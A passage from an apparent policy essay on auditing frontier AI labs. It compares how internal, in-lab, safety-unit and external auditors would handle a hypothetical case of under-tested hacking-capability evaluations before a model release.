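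This case also tests the objection that auditors have no agreed criteria to judge against. Schuett concedes in the 2024 article that methods for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist, and that new ones might soon be out of date. The auditors have no standard showing that five attempts are right and one is wrong. But they can hold the lab to its own framework, ask for the reasoning behind its choices, and check whether the committee saw the evaluator's warning. On the number of attempts, they should say that their view is an opinion and get a second one from outside. If the framework had set no threshold, as with loss of control at Microsoft, they could report little more than that it was missing.

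### The same audit under each arrangement

Group internal audit may already have the computing records from its audits of the lab's costs, which would be an advantage. Comparing versions and approvals would be routine, but the repeated attempts would require one or two technical auditors or a hired specialist. Without them, the group's auditors might rerun the test once, get 16, and give the lab a good rating. That report would give the directors false comfort and be worse than no report, unless the auditors had stated plainly that they did not assess the quality of the test. A proper finding would go to the head of the lab and, through the chief audit executive, to the audit committee. If another committee oversees AI, the chief audit executive should send it there as well.

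An audit team inside the lab would probably find the evaluator's message fastest, since its members would know whom to ask. Its draft report would go to the lab's leaders, including executives who had approved the release. They might accept the facts but press for gentler wording, so that a finding that the evidence does not support the lab's conclusion becomes a suggestion to "clarify the testing procedure". The group's head of audit should therefore receive the draft on the same day as the lab's leaders and see any later changes. Otherwise the parent's directors might receive only the gentler version.

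The specialists in a separate safety audit unit would be the most likely to try repeated attempts without being told to. They would report to the board committee responsible for safety and copy their reports to the lab's head. But if they had helped to write the testing procedure the year before, they would find it hard to criticise it for not setting the number of attempts, because the lab could point out that they had approved it.

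External auditors' findings would depend on the level of assurance the group had bought. At the limited level, they might run their own hacking tests and get a worrying score, but they would see only a small selection of internal documents and could miss the evaluator's warning. At the moderate level, they would read the decision records and rerun a sample of the lab's tests. If they reran 10 typical tasks once each, they would expect the model to solve four, matching the lab's result, so they too would need to vary the conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditors give the full report to the board and executives, and publish a summary or a version with secrets removed. After the contract ended, someone else would have to check that the lab had done the retest.

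The audit finding would arrive after the launch under every arrangement. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can still add safeguards or restrict access while it retests, but a lab that has published the weights cannot take them back, so the audit can improve only its next decision. A group that publishes weights therefore has a stronger reason to have someone independent check the threshold decision before release, even if this delays the launch.
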